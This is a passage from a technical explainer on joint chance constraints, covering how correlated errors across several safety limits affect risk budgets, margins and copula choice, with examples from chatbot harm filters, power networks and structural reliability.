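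Unequal shares can help when some limits restrict the system more than others. Suppose a chatbot has a 4% risk budget for two limits, and the violence limit blocks many useful replies while the crime limit blocks few. Giving violence 3.5% and crime 0.5%, instead of 2% each, lowers k for violence from 2.05 to 1.81 and raises it for crime to 2.58. The division is best when moving a little more risk from one limit to the other would no longer help.

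Even the best division can't recover the loss from overlap, because the shares still have to add up to the budget. In the earlier example of two identical errors, each limit could safely have the full 4%, but those shares would add up to 8%. The designer can therefore lower one margin only by raising the other, even though both could safely be lower in this example.

Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard (2019), in *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises*, measured how much loss remains. They simulated two masses joined by a spring, with a limit on each mass's position at 20 successive times. All 40 limits had to hold in at least 60% of runs. With the best possible division of the budget, they held in 95.8% of runs, at a control cost of 729.7. The researchers then rewrote the correlated errors as combinations of independent ones, which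 let them multiply probabilities safely. The limits then held in 77.4% of runs, and the control cost fell by 18%, to 597.7. When the requirement was 80%, the saving was 12%. Both requirements are far looser than most safety designers would accept, and overlap is usually larger when failures are common.

### Power networks

Electricity networks are a more practical test case. Solar panels can push the local voltage above its limit, and operators prevent this by discarding ("curtailing") some of the power. Neighbouring panels get the same sunshine, so their voltages tend to be too high at the same time. Baker and Bernstein use this as their example of correlated failures that make equal division wasteful.

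The simulation used a standard test network with eight solar installations and eight voltage limits, and allowed a 2% chance that at least one limit would be violated. The method first learns from past data which limits are in no danger at a given moment and drops them. It then draws 10,000 random forecast errors, counts how often violations of the remaining limits occur together, and adds the total overlap to the risk budget before dividing the budget among those limits. Dropping limits reduces the number of possible overlaps to estimate, from 247 with all eight limits to 11 with four.

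Baker and Toomey had earlier tried a simpler correction on the same test network, with 16 solar installations and a permitted risk of 1%. They subtracted only the cases in which every limit fails at once:

P(at least one fails) ≤ p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) × P(all fail).

| Study | Cost with no margin | Cost with union bound | Cost with tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and Toomey | 73.10 | 93.41 | 92.82 |
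| Baker and Bernstein | 148.40 | 162.63 | 156.93 |

The simpler correction saved only 0.6% of the total cost, probably because all 16 voltages are rarely too high at the same time. Counting the smaller overlaps as well saved a modest but worthwhile 3.5%, or about 40% of what the margins had added to the cost. The highest risk of violation at any time was 2.66% with no margin, 1.85% with the union bound and 1.98% with the tighter bound. The permitted risk was 2%, so the peak risk was already close to the limit with the union bound.

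The larger saving depends on overlaps that Baker and Bernstein estimated as if the operator curtailed nothing. Curtailment makes high voltages rarer, so they also overlap less often, and the enlarged budget could allow too much risk. The final plan stayed within 2% in their simulations, but the calculation alone doesn't guarantee this.

In *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow*, Hou and Roald (2020) adjusted the margins by trial instead of using the bounds. Their network had 24 nodes, with an upper and a lower limit on every generator and power line, and all the limits shared one value of k. They computed a plan, tested it on 10,000 random cases, and raised k if there were too many violations or lowered it if there were too few. For permitted risks of 10%, 5% and 1%, the finished plans had violation rates of 10.01%, 5.00% and 1.00% on fresh cases with normally distributed errors.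 When they instead allowed each limit its own 5% risk, at least one limit was violated in about 16% of cases.

The study did not compare the cost with that of the union bound, so it shows that tuning can meet a risk target but not how much money tuning saves. Tuning also requires enough violations to set the margin. At a permitted risk of 1%, 10,000 cases contain about 100 violations, but at 0.01% they would contain about one, which is far too few.

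Sampling doesn't always reduce caution either. In the scenario approach, a plan has to satisfy every sampled case, and Baker and Toomey put the number of cases at 8,321 for a 1% risk and 37 decisions. In *DC Optimal Power Flow with Joint Chance Constraints*, Peña-Ordieres, Molzahn, Roald and colleagues (2019) found that a method with two tuned settings produced significantly cheaper plans than the scenario approach on several test networks.

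### Is a cautious bound at least safe?

The union bound may not be the right choice even when safety is the priority, because its extra margin can make plans less efficient or even rule out every available one. Hou and Roald warn that conservative methods can cause this second problem, which optimisation researchers call infeasibility.

Suppose five reservoirs must each stay between a lowest and a highest volume, with a total permitted risk of 4%. Dividing the risk equally gives each of the ten limits 0.4% and a k of 2.65, so the permitted range must be at least 5.3 standard deviations wide. If it is only 5 wide, the method accepts no target volume. But if one storm feeds all five reservoirs and their forecast errors are identical, aiming for the middle of each range carries a total risk of only 1.2%. With independent errors the risk would be 6.1%, and rejecting the plan would be correct.

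Water keeps flowing into the reservoirs whether or not the computer finds a plan. The operator still has to choose a volume, perhaps by hastily relaxing a limit, and the original guarantee no longer applies. A drone in the air with no acceptable route is in a similar position. A chatbot can always refuse, so it never runs out of permitted actions, but with wide enough margins it would refuse everything.

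## Measuring how far the errors move together

The narrower bounds in the previous section depend on how often two limits fail together, which a designer has to learn from data. The basic method is to compare the system's estimates with trusted answers and see whether its errors on different limits tend to occur together. This works well for ordinary errors, but rare joint failures are harder to measure because even a large sample may contain none.

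### Errors, not scores

To check the chatbot, a designer collects replies it was not trained on and asks careful reviewers to rate each one for violence and for crime. Subtracting the reviewers' ratings from the chatbot's scores gives two errors for every reply, and the designer needs the correlation between these two errors across the replies.

Correlating the scores themselves would be quicker because it needs no reviewers, but scores also move together when the qualities they measure do. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) notes that better answers tend to be more helpful, correct and coherent. Similarly, a violent reply often describes a crime. Suppose the true levels of these two harms each have a standard deviation of 0.3 across replies, and the errors in their scores each have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true levels have a correlation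 of 0.8 and the errors are independent, the scores have a correlation of 0.72. If instead the true levels are unrelated and the errors have the earlier correlation of 0.64, the scores have a correlation of only 0.064.

Kim and colleagues avoided this problem when they asked language models to rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 résumé–job pairs by hand and compared how the models' ratings differed from their own. They acknowledge that such ratings are subjective, and one wrong human rating can make two models' correct scores both look wrong.

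Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how much bad labels distort the measured correlation between errors. They had ten AI judges, made from five language models with two prompts each, pick the better of two replies in 1,133 cases with trusted answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. When they randomly flipped between 1% and 10% of the trusted answers, the average stayed between 0.208 and 0.226. But mistakes that reviewers share with the system are more worrying. If the reviewers also took "kill a Python process" literally, their ratings would agree with the chatbot's, and the data would not show the shared error.

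Chance can also make errors coincide. When an event with a 70% chance fails to happen, every well-informed forecaster misses in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three language models' forecasts on 568 questions whose answers later became known, and found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Chance misses can contribute to correlations like these. A designer should count them when setting margins, because they too can push a system past its limits, but exclude them when checking whether the models share misconceptions.

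### Rank correlation and confidence intervals

A few very large errors can dominate an ordinary correlation. Kendall's tau is a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the errors. To calculate it, take every possible pair of replies and check whether the reply with the larger violence error also has the larger crime error. Tau is the share of pairs in which it does, minus the share in which it doesn't. For jointly normal errors,

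τ = (2/π) arcsin ρ,

so a correlation of 0.64 corresponds to a tau of 0.44. The lower number doesn't mean weaker dependence. Tau also stays the same if the designer stretches the scale of either error, which makes it convenient for fitting a copula.

Either measure needs a confidence interval, and a common way to get one is the bootstrap. The designer draws replies at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original sample, then recalculates the correlation. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The designer has to keep each reply's two errors together, because drawing them separately would destroy the dependence.

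For jointly normal errors, a measured correlation of 0.64 has a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.72 with 200 replies, and 0.60 to 0.68 with 1,000. Whether 200 replies are enough depends on which failures matter. If two limits each fail 2% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 3.6% at a correlation of 0.55 and 3.3% at 0.72, a difference that hardly affects the margins. The chance that both fail rises from 0.40% to 0.67%, which could decide whether a redundant system is acceptable.

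Yes-or-no errors give wider intervals, especially when the system is rarely wrong. Hossain and colleagues also tested three leading models from different companies on 400 cases. Each was right 91–93% of the time, which left only about 30 errors per model. The average correlation was 0.56, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.68. Even 0.42 is far from independence, and these models made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

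None of these studies measured several harm scores from one model either, so their numbers may not carry over.

### Rare joint failures

The table gives the expected number of joint failures of two limits in 10,000 labelled replies, with jointly normal errors in the third column.

| Chance that each limit fails | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.64 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 52 | 200 |
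| 1% | 1 | 22 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1.2 | 10 |

In the last row, with a correlation of 0.64, the sample has about a 31% chance of containing no joint failures. Seeing none in 10,000 replies only shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.03%, which is 300 times the rate under independence.

Ordinary errors can't fill this gap, because rare failures may have a different cause. Suppose the chatbot's two errors are independent on 999 prompts out of 1,000, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, but on the remaining prompt it misses a coded request and both scores come out 0.5 lower. The correlation over all prompts is then about 0.02. If every estimate is 3.09 standard deviations below its limit, these misses cause about nine joint failures in 10,000 replies. A designer who assumed normal errors with a correlation of 0.02 would expect almost none.

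Tests of language models support this. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas normal distributions fitted to the models' pairwise correlations predicted 2.1% or 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the 95% interval for the true rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, but all of it is above both predictions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were all wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

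The test also has to resemble real use. Chen found that none of 79 science questions was one every model got wrong in multiple-choice form, but all the models failed ten of the same questions when they had to write their own answers.

There are two kinds of correlation here, and confusing them causes large mistakes. If two checks fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, Gorbett and colleagues give the probability that both fail as

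P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where r is the correlation between the yes-or-no failures. For the earlier checkers that wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false statements, an r of 0.26 means that 2.2% of falsehoods get past both. But r isn't the correlation between the underlying errors. If two limits each fail 2% of the time and the underlying errors have a correlation of 0.64, r is only about 0.25. Putting 0.64 into the formula would give a joint failure rate of 1.3%, and putting 0.25 into a normal model would give 0.14%. The true figure is 0.52%.

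Chen made the second of these mistakes in an earlier version of the analysis and warns against it. That version used the correlation between yes-or-no errors in a normal model, which gave a predicted rate of 0.16%, so the observed rate of 5.2% appeared to be 32 times the prediction. With the correct conversion, the observed rate was about 2.5 times the prediction.

### Learning several functions at once

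Sometimes a designer can measure safety only by trying a setting, such as when tuning a drone's flight controller. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that helps choose which settings to try. For every untried setting, it gives a normal distribution for the result, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. σ is smaller near settings the designer has already tried. The designer can then try only settings that pass the usual rule, μ + kσ ≤ b. These settings form the safe set, which can grow after each trial.

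A multi-output Gaussian process learns several functions and their covariance together. In the most common form,

Cov(fₛ(x), fₜ(x′)) = Σₛₜ κ(x, x′),

where κ describes how similar a function's values are at two settings, x and x′, and Σₛₜ describes how closely functions s and t are related. If Σₛₜ is zero for every pair of different functions, the model splits into separate ones. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, describe a similar model for tuning a drone, in which the performance function and the safety function each have a private part and also have a part in common.

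According to *Coupling and selecting constraints in Bayesian optimization under uncertainties* (Pelamatti, Le Riche and colleagues, 2022), a designer who assumes independence trains a separate model for each limit and multiplies the probabilities of meeting the limits. A joint model can therefore change σ as well as k, and the change in σ may be much larger. If two errors are jointly normal and the designer learns one exactly, the standard deviation of the other falls from σ to σ√(1 − ρ²).

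Suppose a reviewer checks the chatbot's crime score and finds the error in it. If the crime and violence errors have a correlation of 0.64, knowing the crime error reduces the standard deviation of the violence error from 0.100 to 0.077, so a margin with k = 2.05 shrinks from 0.205 to 0.158. Without the check, allowing for the same correlation when setting k, as in the earlier example with two limits, lowers the margin only to 0.199. At a correlation of 0.3, the check reduces the standard deviation by only 5%.

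Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler (2023), in *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, used this idea to tune the controllers that keep a chain of lasers synchronised at the European XFEL, an X-ray laser facility in Germany. Bayesian optimisation is a search that uses a model such as a Gaussian process to choose each new trial. The main task was to minimise the synchronisation error while keeping it below a safety threshold of 30. The two other tasks were imperfect simulations of the same system, where unsafe settings could do no harm. Each step used one evaluation of the main task and 15 of the simulations.

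In an illustrative example, adding simulation data enlarged the set of settings that the model certified as safe, whether the simulation was slightly or highly correlated with the main task. The example doesn't measure the gain as a percentage. In a test with five lasers, the method found better settings with fewer evaluations of the main task than two other safe methods, one of them similar to the widely used SafeOpt. With two lasers, it found the best settings at every tested level of simulation error, but needed more evaluations when the simulations were less accurate.

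The correlation itself was uncertain, so Lübsen and colleagues widened the margin to cover a range of plausible correlations. Their proof also requires an allowance for error in the predicted mean, but they left it out of the tests because it would have made the method too cautious. The tested version therefore lacks the full guarantee, and the "real" laser system in these tests was a simulation. The study still shows how related data can make a safe system less cautious. With a joint model, a system may even be able to certify a second safe region that it couldn't reach with a separate model, as in an example in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024).

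Joint models are not always better. Paulson and Lu (2021), in *COBALT*, chose separate Gaussian processes for their optimisation method, partly because correlated ones have more parameters to fit and may predict no better when data are scarce. The number of correlations between limits grows quickly, from one for two limits to 78 for thirteen. Li, Rakitsch and Zimmer (2022), in *Safe Active Learning for Multi-Output Gaussian Processes*, warn that the single best-fitting set of parameters can reflect noise when there is little data, so they average over many plausible sets.

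Another remedy is shrinkage, which Hossain and colleagues used for their judges. It makes the estimates more stable by moving the measured correlations towards zero, and so towards independence. That is the unsafe direction for redundant safeguards with positively correlated errors.

### What the data can't reveal

Pairwise checks can miss joint failures, as the earlier example of three safeguards showed. Chen proves that even exact pairwise correlations don't determine how often three or more models all fail. More pairwise data therefore doesn't always help, and the designer has to count those failures directly.

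*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that judges' scores alone can't expose a mistake that all the judges endorse. Gorbett and colleagues partly solved this by using pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models both accept both statements, they have certainly made the same mistake, and we can tell without knowing which statement is true. Suppose two models both accept the false statement in 10 out of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The test proves that they share an error in at least 6% of pairs. It misses the other 4%, where at least one model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

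Another kind of correlation is between the values that users place on different chatbot replies. For example, people who like reply A may also tend to like reply B. Many developers train reward models, which score replies, on people's choices between pairs of replies. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove that such choices can't determine these correlations for three or more replies, assuming that the values are jointly normal across users. If users value all the replies equally on average, every comparison splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are.

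Asking people to pick the best of three replies can reveal correlations in how they value them. Suppose replies A, B and C are equally popular, but everyone values A and B almost identically, while their opinions of C are unrelated. C then wins about half of the three-way choices, and A and B win about a quarter each. If all three values were independent, each reply would win a third. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices are enough to recover the correlations, except for differences that don't affect any choice. In one simulated test, a model trained on pairwise choices predicted new preferences no better than chance, while one trained on three-way choices was right 79% of the time. The benefit was smaller with real people. On one set of sushi preferences, accuracy rose from 65% to 68%, and on Netflix film ratings, a model that ignored correlation did just as well.

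These correlations are between tastes, not between errors in harm scores. Hossain and colleagues could measure correlated errors from pairwise choices because they had trusted answers to compare those choices with. But adding the same amount to the value of every reply changes no one's choice, however many options there are. If a misread prompt raises the harm score of every possible reply equally, choices between those replies won't reveal it. This matters for safety margins because a designer checking a fixed limit needs ratings of how harmful each reply is, not just which one is worse. A similar problem arises when a designer can observe the result of only one of two possible actions.

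### Estimate, range or bound

A designer can use a measured correlation directly if both ends of its confidence interval lead to the same design. In the example with 200 replies, the risk of breaking at least one limit is between 3.3% and 3.6% at both ends, so a designer who allows a 4% risk can accept the current margins without more data.

If the two ends of the range lead to different designs, the designer should plan for the cautious end or collect more labelled cases. The cautious end is the lower correlation when any one failure causes harm, and the higher correlation when harm occurs only if every safeguard fails. With the same 200 replies, the chance that both checks fail could be as high as 0.67%, so the designer can't yet claim to meet a 0.5% target.

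A bound is the right choice when there are no trusted labels, when the test cases differ from real use, or when joint failures are too rare to count. For any-of failures, the right bound is the union bound. For all-of failures, it is the smallest separate probability or the upper confidence limit from a direct count of joint failures, whichever is lower. If two safeguards each fail 0.1% of the time and never fail together in 10,000 representative cases, the designer can claim a joint failure risk below about 0.03%, but not the 0.0001% found by multiplying the two failure rates.

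## Joining separate uncertainties with a copula

A designer may know the typical size of the errors in two harm scores and how strongly those errors are correlated, but still not know how often both limits fail together, because many joint distributions fit the same measurements. The usual way to pick one is to choose a copula, a function that joins marginal distributions into a joint distribution and specifies all the dependence between them. Different copulas give similar estimates for ordinary errors, but their estimates for rare joint failures can differ severalfold.

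### Sklar's theorem and the procedure

By a theorem that the mathematician Abe Sklar published in 1959, every joint distribution F has a copula C that satisfies

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ)).

Here Fᵢ(xᵢ) is the probability that quantity i is at most xᵢ. The copula turns these separate probabilities into the probability that every quantity is at most its xᵢ at once. In *A general framework for data-driven uncertainty quantification under complex input dependencies*, Torre, Marelli and colleagues (2017) also give the converse, that any copula combines with any set of marginal distributions to form a valid joint distribution. The converse matters more in practice because it lets the designer join a heavy-tailed distribution for the chatbot's violence error with a bell curve for its crime error.

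If the separate limits fail with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the joint chance constraint becomes

C(1 − p₁, …, 1 − pₙ) ≥ 1 − ε.

Under independence, C multiplies its inputs. No copula can make the left side lower than 1 − (p₁ + … + pₙ), which is the union bound in another form, as *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) points out. A designer who splits a risk budget is in effect planning for the least favourable copula.

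With 1,000 replies that reviewers have rated, the procedure for the chatbot runs as follows.

1. Fit a marginal distribution to each score's error.
2. Convert each error to a rank between 0 and 1 by sorting the errors and dividing each one's position by 1,001. This removes the units and the shape of each distribution and leaves only the dependence.
3. Choose a family of copulas and fit its parameters to the ranks, for instance by matching Kendall's tau.
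4. Draw many pairs of ranks from the fitted copula, and use the marginal distributions to turn each rank back into an error.
5. Count the share of simulated pairs in which the failure event happens.
6. Widen or narrow the margins and count again, until the share meets the target.

If the model's joint failure rate were 0.27%, a simulation of 100,000 pairs would contain about 270 joint failures, enough to estimate that rate to within about 12%. Simulating more pairs would make the estimate more precise, but it can't show whether the designer chose the right copula in step 3.

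### Four families and their tails

The families differ most in their tail dependence, the limiting probability that one quantity is extreme given that another is equally extreme. For the lower and upper tails, Torre and colleagues write it as

λ_L = lim C(u, u)/u as u falls to 0, and λ_U = lim (1 − 2u + C(u, u))/(1 − u) as u rises to 1.

The Gaussian copula has the dependence of jointly normal quantities, whatever the marginals:

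C(u, v) = Φ_ρ(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v)),

where Φ_ρ is the joint distribution of two standard normal variables with correlation ρ. Its tail dependence is zero in both tails for any correlation below 1. Joint failures can still be much more common than under independence, but the share of one limit's failures that coincide with the other's shrinks towards nothing as failures get rarer. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025) warns that the Gaussian copula may underestimate joint extremes for this reason, a weakness that was already notorious in credit pricing.

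The Student t copula replaces the normal variables with Student t variables, which are normal variables divided by a shared random scale. When the scale happens to be small, both become large at once. The chatbot would behave this way if some prompts made all its scores unreliable together. The tail dependence is the same at both ends:

λ = 2t_(ν+1)(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

where ν, the degrees of freedom, controls how heavy the tails are and t_(ν+1) is the Student t distribution function with one more degree of freedom. With ν = 4, λ is about 0.08 even at a correlation of zero. Two uncorrelated errors can thus still fail together far more often than independent ones.

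The Clayton copula has tail dependence only in the lower tail:

C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ), with λ_L = 2^(−1/θ) for θ > 0.

The Gumbel copula has it only in the upper tail:

C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ)), with λ_U = 2 − 2^(1/θ) for θ ≥ 1.

In both the Clayton and Gumbel copulas, a larger θ means stronger dependence. The values of θ and ρ can be calculated directly from Kendall's tau, τ. For Clayton, θ = 2τ/(1 − τ), and for Gumbel, θ = 1/(1 − τ). For the Gaussian and Student t copulas, ρ = sin(πτ/2).

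### One rank correlation, several failure rates

Suppose two limits each fail 1% of the time and the errors have a Kendall's tau of 0.5. Under independence, both would fail 0.01% of the time. For a Gaussian copula, ρ is sin(π/4), or 0.707, and numerical integration gives a joint failure rate of 0.27%. For a Clayton copula with the failures in its lower tail, θ is 2 and the rate is

C(0.01, 0.01) = (2 × 0.01⁻² − 1)^(−1/2) = 1/√19,999 = 0.71%.

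The chance that at least one limit fails is always 2% minus the chance that both do.

| Copula | Tail dependence where failures lie | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.27% | 1.73% |
| Student t, ν = 4 | 0.40 | 0.43% | 1.57% |
| Gumbel, failures in upper tail | 0.59 | 0.59% | 1.41% |
| Clayton, failures in lower tail | 0.71 | 0.71% | 1.29% |

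*Use of copula functions in error assessment* (Bhattacharjee, Nanda and Patra, 2025) uses copulas to measure how much assuming independence distorts reliability estimates for series and parallel systems. Here, if the Gaussian copula is correct, assuming independence overstates the any-of risk by about 15% but understates the all-of risk by a factor of 27.

When any single failure counts as a failure overall, the copula that predicts the most joint failures allows the smallest margin. Keeping the chance of any failure at 2% requires a margin of k = 2.33 standard deviations under the union bound, 2.27 under the Gaussian copula and 2.16 under the Clayton copula. With a limit of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest acceptable estimates are 0.267, 0.273 and 0.284, respectively.

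The cautious choice of copula depends on the failure event, as it does when the correlation is uncertain. The Clayton copula allows for joint extremes, so it is cautious for two redundant filters. It is not cautious for two harm limits, because margins set with it let the total risk rise to about 2.6% if the errors actually follow the Gaussian copula.

A designer can also easily put the failures in the wrong tail. If an error is the chatbot's score minus the reviewers' rating, as in the previous section, the dangerous errors are large and negative, so failures lie in the lower tail. If the designer models the true costs instead, failures lie in the upper tail. *Tail Properties of Multivariate Archimedean Copulas* (2010) warns against the related mistake of confusing a copula with its survival copula, which describes the same quantities with their direction reversed. A Clayton copula fitted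 to the costs without reversing them would give a joint failure rate of 0.03%, about one twenty-fourth of the 0.71% above, even though tau is 0.5 in both cases.

### The Nataf transformation

Structural engineers often join uncertain loads and strengths with a method called the Nataf transformation, which is a Gaussian copula under another name. *Applying Polynomial Chaos Expansion to Assess Probabilistic Available Delivery Capability* (2018) sets it out in three steps. The engineer converts each quantity to its rank, uᵢ = Fᵢ(xᵢ), then converts the rank to a standard normal value, zᵢ = Φ⁻¹(uᵢ). The last step removes the correlation. For two quantities it is

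η₁ = z₁ and η₂ = (z₂ − ρz₁)/√(1 − ρ²).

With more quantities, the engineer factors the correlation matrix R into LLᵀ, where L is triangular, and multiplies the list of z values by the inverse of L.

Engineers want independent normal variables because some of their fastest methods require them. The first-order reliability method finds the failure point closest to the origin in the transformed space. If that point is a distance β from the origin, the estimated failure probability is Φ(−β). *Open TURNS* (2015), which describes a software package for such calculations, gives the example of a river whose highest level in a year must not exceed 58 metres. In that example β is 3.04, so the estimated yearly probability of failure is about 0.12%. The method requires far fewer runs of the river model than random sampling would.

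The second step makes each z individually normal, whatever the original distribution was, but it doesn't make the z values jointly normal. The engineer assumes joint normality by describing their dependence entirely with R, and that assumption is the Gaussian copula. *Quadratic Point Estimate Method for Uncertainty Quantification with Dependent Non-Gaussian Inputs* (2026) credits Lebrun and Dutfoy with proving this equivalence in 2009. An engineer who uses the Nataf transformation has therefore assumed zero tail dependence, perhaps unintentionally.

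The correlation in R also differs from the correlation between the original quantities. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) notes that engineers have to solve for the value in R numerically, though approximate formulas exist for some distributions. For example, if two quantities have a correlation of 0.60 and their logarithms are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the underlying normal variables have a correlation of 0.71. Using 0.60 in R would make joint failures look rarer than they are. Fitting through Kendall's tau, which doesn't depend on scale, avoids this problem.

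A more general method, the Rosenblatt transformation, handles any copula. It converts the first quantity to a normal value, then converts each later quantity using its distribution given the earlier ones. Torre and colleagues point out that engineers rarely know these conditional distributions, which helps explain why the Gaussian assumption is popular.

### Slopes, walls and redundant structures

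Several studies by Tang, Li and their co-workers hold the marginal distributions and the correlation fixed and change only the copula. *Impact of copula selection on geotechnical reliability under incomplete probability information* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2013) does this for two uncertain measures of soil strength, cohesion (how well the soil sticks together) and friction angle (how well it resists sliding). The researchers calculated failure probabilities for a slope and a retaining wall with four copulas, including the Gaussian. The probabilities differed considerably, and more so as failure became rarer. The researchers concluded that the Gaussian copula, which engineers often use for convenience without checking it, may greatly underestimate the probability of failure.

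Tang, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of copulas for modeling bivariate distributions on system reliability*, found the same pattern for parallel systems. In the example with two limits, the difference grows quickly as failures become rarer. At a tau of 0.5, the Clayton copula predicts 1.5 times as many joint failures as the Gaussian when each limit fails 10% of the time, 2.6 times as many at 1%, and 4.3 times as many at 0.1%.

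Tang and colleagues also found that the ratio of another copula's failure probability to the Gaussian's can peak at an intermediate correlation. The Gaussian and Clayton copulas agree when the errors are independent and when they are identical, so they can disagree only in between. When each limit fails 1% of the time, the Clayton-to-Gaussian ratio is about 4.8 at a tau of 0.2, 2.6 at 0.5 and 1.4 at 0.8. The choice of copula can therefore matter to designers of redundant safeguards even when the correlation is weak.

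*Parallel Structural System Reliability Analysis from the Copula Viewpoint* reports that the failure probability rises when the tail dependence lies where the failures are. Every copula in that study gave a result within the general bounds for a parallel system, as it must. In the example, those bounds run from 0 to 1%, so every figure in the table falls within them.

*Copula-based approaches for evaluating slope reliability under incomplete probability information* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2015) describes the Nataf result as only one of many possible failure probabilities for a slope. Torre and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with computer models of two trusses, which are frameworks of bars like those in some bridges. When the loads on a truss had tail dependence, the Gaussian copula gave wrong failure probabilities, and a better calculation method didn't help because the loads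 were described wrongly.

These studies show how much the choice of copula can matter when only marginals and a correlation are available. They don't show that the Gaussian copula is usually wrong. With enough data on the failures, an engineer could rule out many of the alternatives.

### More than two limits

The Gaussian copula extends easily to thirteen harm limits, because it needs only a correlation for each of the 78 pairs. The simplest versions of the Clayton and Gumbel copulas have one parameter for all thirteen, so every pair has the same dependence. A Student t copula allows different correlations but has a single ν, which controls how heavy all the tails are.

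Vine copulas allow a different family for each pair. For three errors, the density of the copula is

c₁₂(u₁, u₂) × c₂₃(u₂, u₃) × c₁₃|₂(u₁|₂, u₃|₂),

where the last factor describes how the first and third errors are related once the second is known. On the two trusses, vines gave much more accurate results than the Gaussian copula, even when Torre and colleagues inferred the vine from limited data. But thirteen limits would need 78 pair copulas, most of them conditional on other errors. *Power Reserve Procurement Considering Dependent Random Variables with PCE* (2026), a study of how much spare electricity a network should buy, rejects vines because they quickly become unmanageable as the number of quantities grows, and uses a Gaussian copula instead.

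A vine can also fail to capture the kind of joint failure that pairwise checks don't detect, because most software uses the same conditional copula for every value of the second error. In the earlier example, where the third safeguard misses whenever the other two do, the first and third misses coincide if the second safeguard misses and never coincide if it doesn't. The dependence averages to zero over these two cases, so a vine simplified this way would probably treat the three misses as independent.

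### Copulas in chance constraints

An optimiser can use a copula directly instead of simulating and adjusting margins by trial. The Clayton and Gumbel copulas belong to the Archimedean family, which means that a decreasing function ψ, called the generator, converts the joint probability into a sum:

C(u₁, …, uₙ) = ψ⁻¹(ψ(u₁) + … + ψ(uₙ)).

*Convexity of chance constraints for elliptical and skewed distributions* (Zhang and Lisser, 2025) uses this to split a joint chance constraint into separate ones. If the shares y₁, …, yₙ add up to 1, the joint constraint holds if each limit i holds with probability at least ψ⁻¹(yᵢψ(1 − ε)). This is like dividing a risk budget, except that the generator ψ allows for the overlap between failures.

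For the Gumbel copula, ψ(t) is (−ln t)^θ, and with equal shares each limit must hold with probability

(1 − ε)^(n^(−1/θ)).

Suppose the chatbot has a total allowance of 4% and the true costs follow a Gumbel copula with θ = 2. With two limits, each may fail 2.85% of the time, and k falls from 2.05 under an equal split to 1.90. With thirteen, each may fail 1.13% of the time, and k falls from 2.74 to 2.28. The highest acceptable estimate then rises from 0.226 to 0.272, which could let through many borderline replies. If some pairs of limits are less dependent than the model assumes, the true total risk could exceed 4%.

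Zhang and Lisser trace the use of copulas in such constraints to Henrion and Strugarek. Most later work assumes the copula doesn't depend on the decision, but decisions can change how errors are related. For example, a drone's route determines whether two obstacles are on the same side of it or on opposite sides. Zhang and Lisser let a Gumbel copula vary with the decision and prove that, under certain conditions, the set of permitted decisions is convex if the required probability is high enough. In a convex set, every point on the line between two permitted decisions is also permitted, so an optimiser with a linear objective can't get stuck at a plan that is better than its neighbours but worse than a distant one.

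The designer may not trust any single copula. *Data-driven Approximation of Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints using Bayesian Credible Intervals* (2023) considers a weaker assumption, that the true copula is at least as high everywhere as some chosen copula. If the chosen copula is independence, this gives the earlier rule that independence is a safe assumption for any-of failures when the limits tend to hold together. Choosing a copula with more dependence permits thinner margins, but the designer needs evidence for that choice.

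### Prediction regions

Conformal prediction sets margins from a model's past errors without assuming a shape for their distribution. For one prediction and a 90% target, the designer collects errors on cases outside the training data and uses a margin that covers about 90% of them. The 90% guarantee holds if new cases are like the collected ones. With several predictions, the region has to contain all the true values at once, and the union bound divides the permitted 10% miss rate among the predictions.

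Messoudi, Destercke and Rousseau (2021), in *Copula-based conformal prediction for Multi-Target Regression*, replaced this division with a copula. They converted the errors to ranks, estimated a copula from them, and searched for a common rank at which the predictions would all hold at once as often as required. They compared independence, a Gumbel copula and the empirical copula on eight datasets with 2 to 16 outputs. The empirical copula assumes no parametric family and gives the share of past cases in which every error's rank was below the chosen value.

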